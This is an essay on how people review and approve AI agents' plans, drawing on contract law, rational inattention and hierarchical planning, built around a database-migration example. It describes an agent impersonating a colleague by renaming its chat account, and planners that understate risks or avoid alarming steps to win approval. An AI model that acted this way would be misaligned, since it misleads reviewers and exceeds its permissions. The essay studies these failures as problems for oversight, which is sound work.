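When people agree to things they don't understand, lawmakers often respond by requiring the other side to tell them more. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that this hardly ever works, whether the subject is loans, surgery or software. Patients who have just had far more explanation than a clinic could normally offer can typically answer only a third to a half of simple questions about it. One software company hid an offer in its licence to pay $1,000 to anyone who got in touch, and the first person did so after four months and 3,000 downloads.

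Ben-Shahar and Schneider think mandated disclosure is itself at fault, not its execution. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them clearly, and the public has to find, understand and use them. If any of these steps fails, the disclosure fails. Simpler language helps less than one would hope, because explaining technical terms in plain words makes the document longer. A plan also gets longer when an agent replaces a familiar label such as "restore last night's backup" with an explanation for the head of sales.

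Their most important point for plans is what they call the accumulation problem. They describe an imaginary consumer, Chris, who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the toaster's label to the soccer league's rules, and has little time for anything else. Any one of these might be worth reading if it were the only one. Shortening a plan from 600 lines to 30 doesn't solve this problem if the agent then submits twenty plans a day, because the approver still has 600 lines to read.

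Disclosure seems to work in some situations, so Ben-Shahar goes too far when he writes, in a 2014 post about the book that grew out of this work, that it "does not work, cannot be fixed". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that the book ignores many such situations. Even the 2010 article acknowledges that nutrition labels have had some success. Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became compulsory, although tastes may already have been changing.

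Format may matter as well. *Blind Consent?*, by Robert Bartlett and Victoria Plaut, suggests that a short, readable version of a contract can lead more people to read and understand the terms, and disputes the common view that people skip contracts because they can't mentally process them. However, in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar argues that people see the terms as a nuisance that keeps them from what they came for, and that shortening the terms alone won't change this. A developer waiting for an agent to start work may feel much the same about its plan.

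Marotta-Wurgler (2012) writes in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that, to help, disclosure has to get more people to read, and what they read has to affect their decisions. Disclosure could also help by changing what the discloser does. An agent that must write "delete the backups before checking the new copy" might notice the mistake and correct it before anyone reads the line. Such effects aren't always good. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite evidence that when hospitals had to publish their results, some became reluctant to treat the sickest patients. An agent trained to win approval might likewise learn to avoid useful steps that look alarming.

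### What an approval covers in law

Because people often approve contracts without reading them, contract law limits what that approval can bind them to. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that people who sign a standard form agree specifically to the few terms they negotiated and to the general type of deal. They give the remaining terms only "blanket assent", which covers those that are not unreasonable and don't undermine the negotiated ones.

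The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule. A term in a standard form is not part of the contract if the party relying on it had reason to believe the other would not have signed knowing it was there. This test is very close to the definition of a consequential detail. American courts can also strike down a term as unconscionable, but generally only if the buyer had no meaningful chance to agree to it and the term is shockingly one-sided.

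English courts expect special notice of surprising terms. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987), an advertising agency returned 47 borrowed photographic transparencies late. The delivery note set a charge of £5 a day for each one, which came to £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal allowed only a much smaller, reasonable fee, because a condition that harsh and unusual needed more notice than ordinary printing on the note. Germany's civil code goes further and excludes clauses so unusual that the other side need not expect them.

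The European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms protects consumers even from terms they could have expected. A term the parties didn't negotiate individually doesn't bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at their expense. If the wording is unclear, courts choose the meaning that favours the consumer. The price and the main subject of the contract are largely exempt from the fairness test if they are plainly worded, presumably because people do look at those.

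These rules suggest how to interpret a reviewer's approval of the five phases of the database plan:

| What the agent does | Does approving the phases cover it? |
|---|---|
| Moves the data over a direct encrypted connection | Yes, this is an ordinary way to move data |
| Moves the data through a private storage folder | Yes, for the same reason |
| Opens that folder to anyone with the link | No, few reviewers would agree to this if they knew |
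| Deletes the backups after the new copy passes its check | Probably, if the company normally does this when it retires a system |
| Deletes the backups before the check | No, this undermines the purpose of a safe move |

The reviewer has specifically approved moving the database to the new host and given blanket assent to the usual ways of doing it. The agent has to point out any other action and get a separate answer on it.

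*Interfoto* also bears on the longer version of the plan. Step 22 is "delete the stored backups", and an agent could argue that a reviewer who approved the 30 steps agreed to it. But nothing in the plan marks the surprising part, which is that the check comes four steps after the deletion. Listing the two steps in order is like printing the daily charge on the delivery note. The European rule on unclear wording would help an automated check decide whether "clean up the old system" permits the deletion. The automated check should choose the meaning that protects the reviewer, and stop.

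Whether an action is surprising still depends on the reader. A database administrator might expect the agent to delete the backups at some point, while the head of sales might be astonished. The agent also has to recognise that an action is unusual before it can flag it, so it won't mention the deletion if it sees nothing wrong with the order of the steps. Even if an approval rule makes the deletion unauthorised, the agent may not realise that it is.

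### Where plans differ from contracts

Some differences between plans and terms of service make plans more worth reading. A customer can't cross out a clause, but a reviewer can tell the agent to run a check earlier, and Claude Code users ask for changes to many plans. Most contract terms also cover events that may never happen, whereas the agent is expected to carry out every step of its plan. And since the agent writes each plan for one user and one job, a reader can't assume the text is the same as last time.

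The reviewer may also be a professional who is paid to check plans and is accountable for the result. That should help, but experts can still find a text hard to understand. Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote Elizabeth Warren, who taught contract law at Harvard, as saying that she couldn't understand half of a credit card agreement.

For these reasons, the reading rates for licences probably understate how often people read plans, particularly serious ones such as moving a customer database. They may be a better guide to the twentieth minor plan of the day, when the reviewer expects no trouble and wants to get on with the work. Nobody has measured which of these cases plan approval more closely resembles.

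Blanket assent is more dangerous for plans than for contracts. The law can be generous about what people sign because a judge can review the terms later, in many cases before anything irreversible has happened. A court would have refused to enforce NameDrop's kidney clause, and Interfoto's customer kept most of its money because it could dispute the bill before paying. But if the agent deletes the backups and the new copy turns out to be damaged, a ruling that the reviewer never agreed to the deletion won't restore the records. A person or a piece of software therefore has to check that the approval covers the deletion before command 421 runs.

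## Which parts of a plan deserve a closer look?

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he suggests counting the time you spend reading a newspaper as part of its cost. He also argues that a new computer system saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out.

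An agent that works out 600 commands and shows the reviewer all of them fails Simon's test. Showing five phases instead would pass, but the reviewer then has to decide which collapsed steps to open.

### What a look is worth

Suppose a reviewer will approve a plan unless they find something wrong with it. There is a chance p that one collapsed step contains a serious flaw, which would cost L. If the reviewer leaves the step closed, the average loss is pL. If they open it, they spend c on reading and spot the flaw with probability q, so the average loss is c + p(1 − q)L. Opening the step is therefore better when

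p × q × L > c

The left-hand side is the value of the information, which is the chance of a serious flaw times the chance of spotting it times the loss avoided.

This value varies widely between steps of the database plan. Step 22 deletes the stored backups. Say there is a 2% chance that its commands also delete something irreplaceable, such as another database's backups. If a reader would notice this 60% of the time, and the company would otherwise lose 500 hours of work, opening the step is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 hours. Step 8 exports the customer records. There might be a 20% chance that it writes dates in the wrong format, which a reader would notice 90% of the time and which would take half an hour to fix later. Opening step 8 is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 hours, or about five minutes. If each step takes a quarter of an hour to read, the reviewer should open step 22 and leave step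 8 closed, even though step 8 is ten times as likely to be wrong.

These figures are guesses, but rough guesses are enough. Rearranging the rule shows that a step is worth opening when the chance of a flaw is above c ÷ (qL), which is about 0.08% for step 22 and 56% for step 8. A reviewer who has no idea whether the chance is 0.5% or 5% can still decide to open step 22 and leave step 8 closed.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly objects to one sound step in ten, and each objection wastes two hours, opening a step is worth about 0.2 hours less. That hardly matters for step 22 but could change the choice in a closer case. Opening a step is worth nothing if no finding would change the decision, for example because the old host shuts down tonight and the move has to go ahead.

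### Opening a plan one line at a time

A reviewer can apply the rule repeatedly. They start by estimating how much the value of opening each of the five phases exceeds the effort of reading it, and open the phase with the largest difference. The steps inside it then become candidates too. After each look, the reviewer revises the estimates and opens the best remaining phase or step, stopping when time runs out or nothing left is worth the effort of reading.

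Here is how someone with 40 minutes might read the database plan, using made-up estimates:

| Line opened | Chance of flaw × chance of spotting it × loss | Value | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 4, clean up the old system | 5% × 30% × 500 hours | 7.5 hours | 3 minutes |
| Step 22, delete the stored backups | 2% × 60% × 500 hours | 6 hours | 15 minutes |
| Phase 2, move the data | 4% × 25% × 300 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
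| Step 9, upload the file to a storage folder | 3% × 70% × 200 hours | 4.2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Phase 3, switch the applications over | 10% × 50% × 8 hours | 0.4 hours | 3 minutes |

The resulting view is 58 lines long and shows some phases in more detail than others. Phases 1 and 5 are still labels, phase 3 is shown as steps, and phases 2 and 4 are shown as steps with one step in each written out as commands. The view includes command 162, which opens the folder to anyone with the link.

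When time is short, ranking lines by value per minute of reading can be better than ranking them by net value. Suppose one line is worth 6 hours and takes an hour to read, while four others are worth 3 hours each and take 15 minutes each. The long line has the highest net value, but a reviewer with only an hour would gain 12 hours by reading the four short ones instead.

### Faults that no single step contains

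The reviewer in the table would still approve the loss of the backups, because the late check is inside phase 5, which didn't seem worth opening. The danger comes from the order of steps 22 and 26, so a reviewer who estimates risk one step at a time won't find it in either step.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that went wrong in this way. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The researchers point out that none of these steps is a familiar kind of error, and that the damage came from how they connected.

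Some steps are worth opening only as a pair. Suppose step 8 writes account balances in cents and step 11 reads them as dollars. Neither choice is wrong in itself, so opening just one of the steps can't reveal the mismatch and has a value of zero. A reviewer following the procedure will therefore open neither, even if opening both would take half an hour and save an expected 2.4 hours (a 3% chance of a mismatch × an 80% chance of spotting it × a loss of 100 hours).

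Opening a phase can look worthless for a similar reason. A reviewer may find no fault in the six labels inside but still learn from them which step to open next. A reviewer who counts only the faults visible in the labels will open too few phases.

Valuing every pair of steps would take 435 more estimates. Grouping steps by what they affect would take less work. Steps 22, 23 and 26 all concern copies of the customer data, so the agent could present them as one group, and the reviewer could decide whether to examine that group in detail. But someone has to know what each step affects, and the labels may not show it.

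### When it pays not to look

In practice, people also choose how carefully to look, and the economic theory of rational inattention covers that choice. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled people as if everything they observe reached them through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow internet connection. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied the idea to choices between separate options, such as approving or rejecting. Their decision-maker maximises

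average payoff − λ × information acquired

where λ (lambda) is the price of a unit of information. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, which they measure by entropy. To calculate entropy, multiply the probability of each possibility by its logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A reviewer who thinks a plan is equally likely to be good or bad has 0.69 nats of uncertainty, and one who is 95% sure that it is good has about 0.2.

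Let rejecting a plan pay 0 and approving it pay v, which the reviewer doesn't know beforehand. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy is to approve with probability

P e^(v/λ) ÷ (P e^(v/λ) + 1 − P)

where P is the share of all plans that the reviewer approves. Someone who follows this strategy still makes mistakes, but makes fewer of them when they would be costly. The best P is the one that maximises the average of λ ln(P e^(v/λ) + 1 − P).

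Approving without looking means setting P to 1. This is the best choice if lowering P slightly from 1 would not raise that average. The slope of the average at P = 1 is λ times (1 minus the average of e^(−v/λ)), so the reviewer should stay at 1 as long as the average of e^(−v/λ) is no more than 1. If a good plan gains 1, a bad plan loses 10, and p is the chance that a plan is bad, the condition is

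(1 − p)e^(−1/λ) + p e^(10/λ) ≤ 1

which gives

p ≤ (1 − e^(−1/λ)) ÷ (e^(10/λ) − e^(−1/λ))

With λ = 5, the threshold is 2.8%. If fewer than 2.8% of plans are bad, the reviewer does best to approve them all unread. With λ = 2, information is cheaper and the threshold falls to 0.27%. A similar calculation shows when to reject plans unread. In between, the reviewer looks, but not carefully enough to catch everything:

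| Price of information (λ) | Approve unread if the chance of a bad plan is below | Reject unread if it is above | Bad plans approved when 5% are bad | Good plans rejected when 5% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 20% | 48% | 11% |

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes the same pattern for an employer, who accepts or rejects an applicant without further study when their background already looks good enough or bad enough.

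A better agent can therefore lead a reviewer to approve more bad plans. With λ = 5, if 5% of plans are bad, the reviewer approves about half of the bad ones, or 2.4 in every 100 plans. If the agent improves and only 2.7% are bad, the reviewer stops checking and approves all the bad ones, or 2.7 in every 100 plans. The reviewer is still better off because they save the effort of checking. This resembles the prevalence effect in baggage screening, except that here the reviewer is choosing sensibly.

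But it is sensible only from the reviewer's point of view. Suppose an employee with λ = 2 bears 2 of the 10 units of loss and the company bears the rest. The employee's threshold for approving a plan unread is then 19% instead of 0.27%. The company could narrow the gap by making employees more accountable or by making checking easier.

The formula does badly with rare disasters. If a bad plan loses 100 instead of 10 and λ is 5, the reviewer should approve unread only if the chance of a bad plan is below about one in 2.7 billion. The threshold is so low because a reviewer who is almost certain that a plan is good has little uncertainty left to remove, and in this theory removing it takes almost no effort. But reading twenty commands takes just as long whether or not the reviewer expects a fault. Maćkowiak and colleagues give Sims's example of a prospector who can find out whether there is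 oil only by paying for a test well, and they recommend a model with a cost for each observation in such cases. Opening a collapsed step is more like drilling a test well, so the simpler fixed-cost rule fits better.

Entropy is a better measure when reviewers can ask any question they like. A reviewer who can ask "does any command let outsiders read the records?" and get a reliable answer can rule out that fault with little effort, however many commands the plan has.

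### Do people direct their attention this way?

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed people a screen of red and blue balls and paid them according to whether their choice suited the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time, but people often didn't bother to count.

Participants' attention responded to what was at stake. When Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct choice, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of the general theory, which makes no assumption about how much effort attention takes. They acknowledge that this test was fairly easy to pass. In another experiment, adding a new option could make people more likely to choose an existing one. This can't happen in models where attention stays fixed, but it makes sense if the new option gives people a reason to look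 more carefully.

The entropy-based version of the theory did worse. People typically responded less to higher rewards than it predicts. They also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50, although it predicts equal accuracy when the payoffs are the same. Dean and Neligh (2023) reached the same conclusion in the published paper. So the thresholds of 2.8% and 0.27% illustrate the logic but don't predict what any real reviewer will do. Raising the stakes for reviewers may also produce less extra care than the formula suggests, and a fault that closely resembles normal practice will probably take more effort to spot.

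A field experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, which Maćkowiak and colleagues review, studied a choice more like opening a collapsed step. The researchers answered job and apartment advertisements under invented names and included a link to a résumé or personal website to see who clicked. Employers gave less attention to applicants from negatively stereotyped groups, while landlords gave them more. Both patterns follow from the value of information. An employer who rejects most applicants gains little by reading about one who already seems unlikely to succeed, whereas a landlord who accepts most applicants gains most by reading about those who seem doubtful.

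By this logic, plan reviewers should look hardest at whatever seems suspicious, because they approve most of what they see. But in both of the experiment's markets, the way people directed their attention made applicants from the stereotyped group more likely to be rejected. Wrong beliefs do more harm when they also determine what a person looks at. A reviewer who wrongly believes that hand-over phases are harmless, for example, will never open one and discover the mistake.

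People sometimes avoid information for reasons the theory doesn't cover. Investors log in to their accounts less after the market falls, and are considerably more likely to log in when they expect a high balance. A reviewer who badly wants the database move to go ahead may avoid looking at the step most likely to stop it. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect the theory to work best for decisions that people make repeatedly, because they have time to learn what is worth looking at. It should therefore fit a stream of small plans better than a database move that happens once in five years.

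### Learning where to look

An organisation that reviews many plans can learn which kinds of step need checking. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study a closely related problem in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*. A firm uses AI to predict the average answer to each of many survey questions, and it can pay people to answer some of them to correct the predictions. The AI is more reliable on some questions than on others, and the firm has to find out which while spending a fixed budget.

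If the firm did know, the best number of human answers for each question would be proportional to

√(w × A ÷ c)

where w is the question's importance, A is the variation in people's answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained, and c is the cost of an answer. The square root makes the allocation less lopsided than one might expect. A question that is 100 times as important should get 10 times as many answers, other things being equal, because each further answer to the same question adds less than the one before.

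The firm can reach this allocation one answer at a time by always choosing the question with the highest w × A ÷ (c × n²), where n is the number of answers that question already has. This value is roughly how much the next answer would reduce the error per unit of cost. If two questions have 10 answers each, the value is 0.04 for the harder one, with A = 4, and 0.01 for the easier one, with A = 1.

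When A is unknown, a firm that uses only the latest estimate can mistake a hard question for an easy one and stop asking it if the first few answers happen to match the predictions. Ye and colleagues therefore add a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is larger for questions with fewer answers, so the firm keeps returning to questions it knows little about.

In simulations, the method was as accurate as spreading the answers evenly, with up to 22.7% fewer answers. On a real survey of 68 questions and over 2,000 people, where all questions had equal importance and cost, it needed at most 4.5% fewer answers. In constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty all varied, its error was up to 40% lower than with an even spread.

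The steps of a plan vary far more in importance than those survey questions, so allocating human checks carefully might save more effort there. A company could group steps into categories such as "deletes data", "changes who has access" and "exports a file", then shift its checking toward the categories where reviewers keep finding faults. But the method estimates averages, to which every human answer in a survey adds information, while a plan reviewer is looking for a rare fault and may miss it. Hundreds of uneventful checks on deletions would show that bad deletions are uncommon, but the next one could still be bad.

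The bonus for uncertainty is still worth copying. The procedure for opening a plan lacks one, so a category that looks safe at the start may never be opened. Reviewers could correct this by spending some of their time on lines picked at random, which would have given the reviewer in the table some chance of opening phase 5.

### Who supplies the risk estimates?

The main weakness of all these methods is that the reviewer has to estimate a step's risk before seeing its details. The reviewer cannot tell from the label of step 9, for example, that the folder is public.

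Records of past failures can help a little. Wang and colleagues had an AI model read 95 failed agent runs and trace each failure to its origin. The median failure began 18% of the way through the run, which is a reason to look closely at early steps. But these were mostly question-answering tasks, and a study of failures alone can't show how often early steps go wrong. Late steps can also deserve a close look. In the database plan, the agent deletes the backups nearly three quarters of the way through.

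The planner is a poor judge of its own mistakes, even though it knows what each step contains and is therefore the obvious source of estimates. If it had realised that the folder would be open to strangers, it would presumably have changed the setting. It could also know about a risk and understate it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a similar problem among scientists. An author divides their effort between sound work and making the work look good, which helps only if nobody checks properly. If the chance of a proper check is q, the return on appearance is (1 − q)γ, where γ measures how well appearance works on people who don't check. As checks become rarer, authors put more effort into appearance. Once the return on appearance is at least as high as the return on the first bit of sound work, they put all their effort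 into appearance.

This is a theoretical model with assumed payoffs, and an agent, unlike an author, has no career to protect. But if developers train an agent on whether people approve its plans, that training could reward low risk estimates in the same way. An estimate that was too low would be hard to catch, because reviewers would spend their time on the steps the planner rated as risky. A planner that also writes the summary would have even more influence over where reviewers look.

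Reviewers can depend less on the planner if they first consider the possible loss, not the chance of a flaw. They don't need anyone's estimate to know that losing every copy of the customer records would be a disaster. A step that could waste 500 hours is worth opening even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 1,200. This works as long as the step's label shows what could be lost, for example "delete the stored backups" rather than "clean up the old system."

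Opening lines at random also tests the planner's estimates. Suppose it rates 200 steps at a 0.1% risk each, and reviewers open all of them and find three serious flaws. If the estimates were right, three or more flaws would turn up in only about one in 900 such tests, so the reviewers would have good reason to stop trusting the planner. But at 15 minutes a step, the test takes 50 hours. Finding no flaws in 200 steps would also prove little, since reviewers would usually find none whether the true risk was 0.1% or 0.01%. Even if they never missed a flaw, they would have to open about 3,000 steps, which would take 750 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one at a rate of 0.1%.

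## When can a high-level plan be carried out as approved?

A reviewer who approves a step without opening it assumes the agent can carry it out. But an agent may write "switch the applications over" before it knows how, and learn halfway through the move that it can't. Researchers in automated planning have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because many of their programs also start with a rough plan and fill in the details later.

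### Planning with the details left out

In these programs, an action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can start, and effects, which are the facts it changes. *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) introduced ABSTRIPS, a planner that ranks preconditions by how critical they are. It first makes a plan that satisfies only the most critical preconditions. Then it adds the next most critical ones, finds where the plan no longer works, and inserts actions to fill the gaps. It repeats this until the plan satisfies every precondition.

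For a simplified version of the database move, suppose the new host is already running and the planner knows three main actions.

| Action | Critical precondition | Precondition ignored at first |
|---|---|---|
| Move the data | The new host is running | Nobody is changing the old database |
| Switch the applications over | The data is on the new host | The applications have passwords for the new database |
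| Clean up the old system | No application uses the old system | The new copy has passed its check |

With only the critical preconditions, ABSTRIPS would produce a three-step plan: move, switch, clean up. When the other preconditions are restored, the planner adds a step before each of these: "pause changes to the old database", "create new passwords" and "check the new copy". The original three actions stay in the same order. The check now comes before the clean-up, so this plan doesn't have the backup fault, but only because somebody listed the check as a precondition of cleaning up.

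Sometimes no added action can fill the gap. Suppose the agent's five-phase plan puts the clean-up before the hand-over, and the hand-over includes a check that compares the new copy with the old database. The plan leaves out the requirement that the old database still exists, because at the level of phases it looks like a detail. Once the planner restores that requirement, the hand-over needs a database that the clean-up has erased, and no action inserted between the two can bring it back. The planner has to return to the top level, which is known as backtracking, and put the hand-over before the clean-up.

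ABSTRIPS starts with a rough order of importance from its user, then treats a fact as a detail if a short plan can achieve it once the more important facts hold. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* found that this method implicitly assumes that the details are independent, and that planning can get worse when they aren't. For example, it's easy to pause changes to the database or to keep the online shop open during the move, but it may be impossible to do both. Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues add in *Calculating Criticalities* that a short plan may still be hard to find. They warn that if there are many alternative abstract plans to try, backtracking can take exponentially longer than planning without abstraction.

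### Three properties and their limits

Researchers responded by defining properties that would make an abstract plan more trustworthy. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) compares three of them. To state them in symbols, let S₀ be the set of plans that solve a problem in full detail, and S₁ the set of plans that solve the simplified version.

An abstraction has the upward solution property if every solvable problem also has an abstract solution:

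S₀ ≠ ∅ ⇒ S₁ ≠ ∅

ABSTRIPS has this property because a plan that works with all the preconditions also works with fewer. The property is most useful for ruling out detailed plans. If an agent can't find a five-phase plan, it needn't look for 600 commands. But as Helmert notes, the property implies no relationship between the abstract plan and the detailed one. The five phases that the reviewer approves may not resemble any plan that would work.

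Ordered monotonicity does connect the two plans. Knoblock, in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, defines it as a guarantee that filling in details never disturbs what the abstract plan has established. If F₁ is the set of facts that the abstract level keeps track of, the property amounts to this:

for every π in S₁ and every refinement π′ of π, the actions added in π′ change no fact in F₁

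Suppose F₁ covers where the data is and which host the applications use. Then the agent couldn't fill in phase 4 by sending the applications back to the old host for an hour, but it could still delete the backups, because F₁ doesn't cover them.

Knoblock's program, ALPINE, builds abstractions with this property from formal descriptions of the actions and the problem. It looks for facts that interact, and treats something as a detail only if the planner can deal with it later without changing the more abstract facts. In one of Knoblock's examples, a robot moves boxes between rooms, and doors are a detail because the robot can open them as it goes. But if the goal is to close a particular door, the robot may have to plan a route to reach it, and the door is no longer a detail. ALPINE therefore chooses the details separately for each problem.

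Ordered monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists. A plan that nobody can carry out satisfies it automatically, because the plan has no refinements that could violate it.

The reviewer needs the third property. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, say that an abstraction has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem is solvable, every abstract solution has a workable refinement:

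S₀ ≠ ∅ ⇒ for every π in S₁, some π′ in S₀ refines π

Here a refinement keeps the actions of π in their original order and adds others only to satisfy the restored preconditions. If the phases of the database plan had this property, and the move was possible at all, the agent could carry out any five-phase solution that the reviewer approved, though it might be slow. This would not guarantee that the reviewer would accept every way of carrying it out.

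Few abstractions have this property. Ordered monotonicity is easier to achieve, but Bacchus and Yang point out that it is often so strict that the only abstraction satisfying it is a trivial one, with a single level and nothing left out.

### When some abstract plans are dead ends

Since the downward refinement property usually doesn't hold, Bacchus and Yang asked how much abstraction helps without it. In their model, each abstract plan has B possible refinements at the next level down. Each plan can be refined further with probability p, independently of the others. The planner tries one plan at a time and backtracks when it reaches one it can't refine.

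If every abstract plan can be filled in at the next level of detail (p = 1), the planner never has to backtrack. With enough levels, its work grows linearly with the length of the finished plan, whereas without abstraction it grows exponentially. The linear growth assumes that the gaps between abstract steps are small and that the planner can fill each one separately.

Abstraction also works well if p is below 1/B. A plan then has, on average, less than one workable refinement, so the planner finds dead ends after a level or two and wastes little work on them.

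When p is between 1/B and 1, a plan that will eventually fail can survive several levels first, and each extra level multiplies the work by roughly pB. With ten possible refinements (B = 10) and p = 0.5, each level multiplies the work by five. Bacchus and Yang (1992), in *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, conclude that abstraction doesn't necessarily save any work at these intermediate probabilities. Most real cases fall in this range, because B is usually large and so 1/B is close to zero. In their experiments, abstraction helped only when most abstract plans could be refined, and it sometimes made the planner slower when they couldn't.

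A dead end wastes some of a planning program's computing time and, if the reviewer has already approved the plan, also invalidates the approval. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of finding a way to carry out each line of a plan, independently of the other lines. Its chance of carrying out all five phases is then 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%, but its chance of carrying out all 30 steps is only 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%. To have a 90% chance of completing the 30 steps as approved, it would need a success rate of about 99.65% on each.

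This comparison favours the shorter plan because it assumes that a whole phase is as dependable as a single step. If all six steps in a phase had to work exactly as written, the phase would succeed with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, and all five phases with probability 0.21 again. A phase can do better only if there is more than one way to complete it. With two independent ways, each with a 0.74 chance of working, the probability of completing all five phases rises to 0.70, and with three ways, to 0.91.

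An agent can keep to a vague plan more often than a detailed one because the vague plan allows more ways to do the task. If the storage folder turns out to be unavailable, the agent can still "move the data" by courier, but it can't "upload the file to a storage folder". However, a vague plan tells the reviewer less about what will happen. Its advantage also shrinks if the alternatives tend to fail together, as they would if the new host's disk were full.

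An agent could borrow a test that Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT uses to estimate how often refinement will succeed. The program picks random pairs of actions that could follow one another and checks whether a few added actions can connect them without disturbing any higher-level fact. If every possible pair passes at every level, the downward refinement property holds. In the database plan, "erase the old disks" followed by "compare the new copy with the old database" would fail the test.

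They also found that planning usually takes less work when the chance of success rises from one level to the next, because a plan is then less likely to fail when it is almost finished. An agent that needs approval has a similar reason to check the doubtful parts first. It could check whether the new host accepts connections before it submits the five phases, rather than finding out at command 161.

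### Proving that a summary matches the details

Another approach is to describe the world twice, once in broad terms and once in detail, and prove that the two descriptions agree. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* sets out how to do this. A refinement mapping, m, connects the two levels. It assigns each high-level action a program of low-level actions, which can include choices and loops, and it translates each high-level fact into a low-level condition. In the paper's example, which concerns a shipment to a café:

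m(deliver) = unload, then get a signature

m(Delivered) = Unloaded and Signed

The high-level description is a sound abstraction if every situation that the low-level description allows has a matching high-level situation. For two situations to match, the same high-level facts must hold in both. A high-level action must also be possible exactly when its low-level program can run to completion, and the resulting situations must match too.

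Soundness matters to anyone who approves a plan because it guarantees that if the high-level description implies that a sequence of actions is possible and achieves a goal, the sequence has a refinement that achieves the translated goal. The planner can fill in the actions one at a time without having to revise earlier choices. If the low-level description is incomplete, however, the right refinement may depend on facts the planner doesn't have yet, such as which roads are closed.

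It also follows that all the ways of carrying out a high-level sequence have the same effect on the high-level facts. Suppose the designers of a database agent added a high-level fact called Recoverable and mapped it to "a backup exists, or the old disks are intact, or the new copy has passed its check". The description of "clean up the old system" would then have to show whether the records are still recoverable afterwards. Someone reading only the five phases could see that the backups are lost at the end of phase 4.

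This protection covers only facts that have a high-level name, and only at the end of each high-level action, so it would still miss the public folder.

To verify soundness, one has to prove three things about the detailed description:

1. Everything that the high-level description lists as true at the start is true in detail.
2. After any sequence of high-level actions, however the agent has carried them out, the translated precondition of each action holds exactly when its program can run.
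3. Each program changes the high-level facts exactly as the high-level description of the action predicts.

The first is straightforward, and standard techniques for verifying programs can handle the other two. But these techniques need a formal description of both levels, which a plan in English doesn't provide.

Even a sound abstraction can make an impossible plan look possible if the high-level description omits a fact the plan depends on. In the shipping example, priority shipments can't use route B, but the high-level description doesn't record whether this shipment has priority. A plan to take route A and then route B therefore seems possible. The detailed description lists the shipment as express, which counts as priority, so the plan has no refinement. Soundness guarantees a refinement only for plans that can be proved to work from the high-level description. A reviewer should therefore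 ask whether the agent has shown that the plan is possible or has just found no reason why it isn't.

### Abstractions written by language models

Experts have mostly had to write these abstractions by hand, which is slow and expensive. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested whether GPT-4o could write them instead. They gave the model a detailed planning problem in a formal language and asked for a simpler version that served a given purpose, such as ignoring the differences between kinds of accommodation. They ran each of 35 examples five times, and experts scored how many of the necessary changes the model had made correctly.

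| What the model had to do | Examples | Average score for necessary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a property, such as a hotel room's view | 10 | 99.7% |
| Merge alternative actions, such as booking a hotel or an Airbnb | 8 | 97% |
| Merge a sequence of actions, such as entering a username and a password | 11 | 80% |
| Merge alternative sequences, such as two ways of holding a workshop | 6 | 61% |

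These are averages of the published scores for the individual examples. The 97% comes from prompts that included a worked example. Without one, the average was 91%. Models are much better now than GPT-4o was, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing.

When GPT-4o merged a sequence of actions, it usually chose the right actions but often failed to combine their associated facts properly. A refinement depends on those facts because they determine when a merged action can start and what is true afterwards. A reviewer would probably notice a missing phase sooner than a missing precondition, since the phase has its own line.

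The model also merged too much when actions were closely related. It sometimes combined a robot's trip to a restaurant and then to a customer into one action, "pick up and deliver", when the experts wanted two. In the hardest category, the model's explanation of its choices sometimes contradicted what it had written. This is a reason not to treat an agent's explanation of its own summary as evidence that the summary is accurate.

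The researchers used software to check the syntax and to look for a plan in each simplified problem. Neither check can establish soundness, because a planner can find a plan even when the simplified problem misrepresents the real one. The researchers didn't ask the model for a refinement mapping, and they left formal verification for later.

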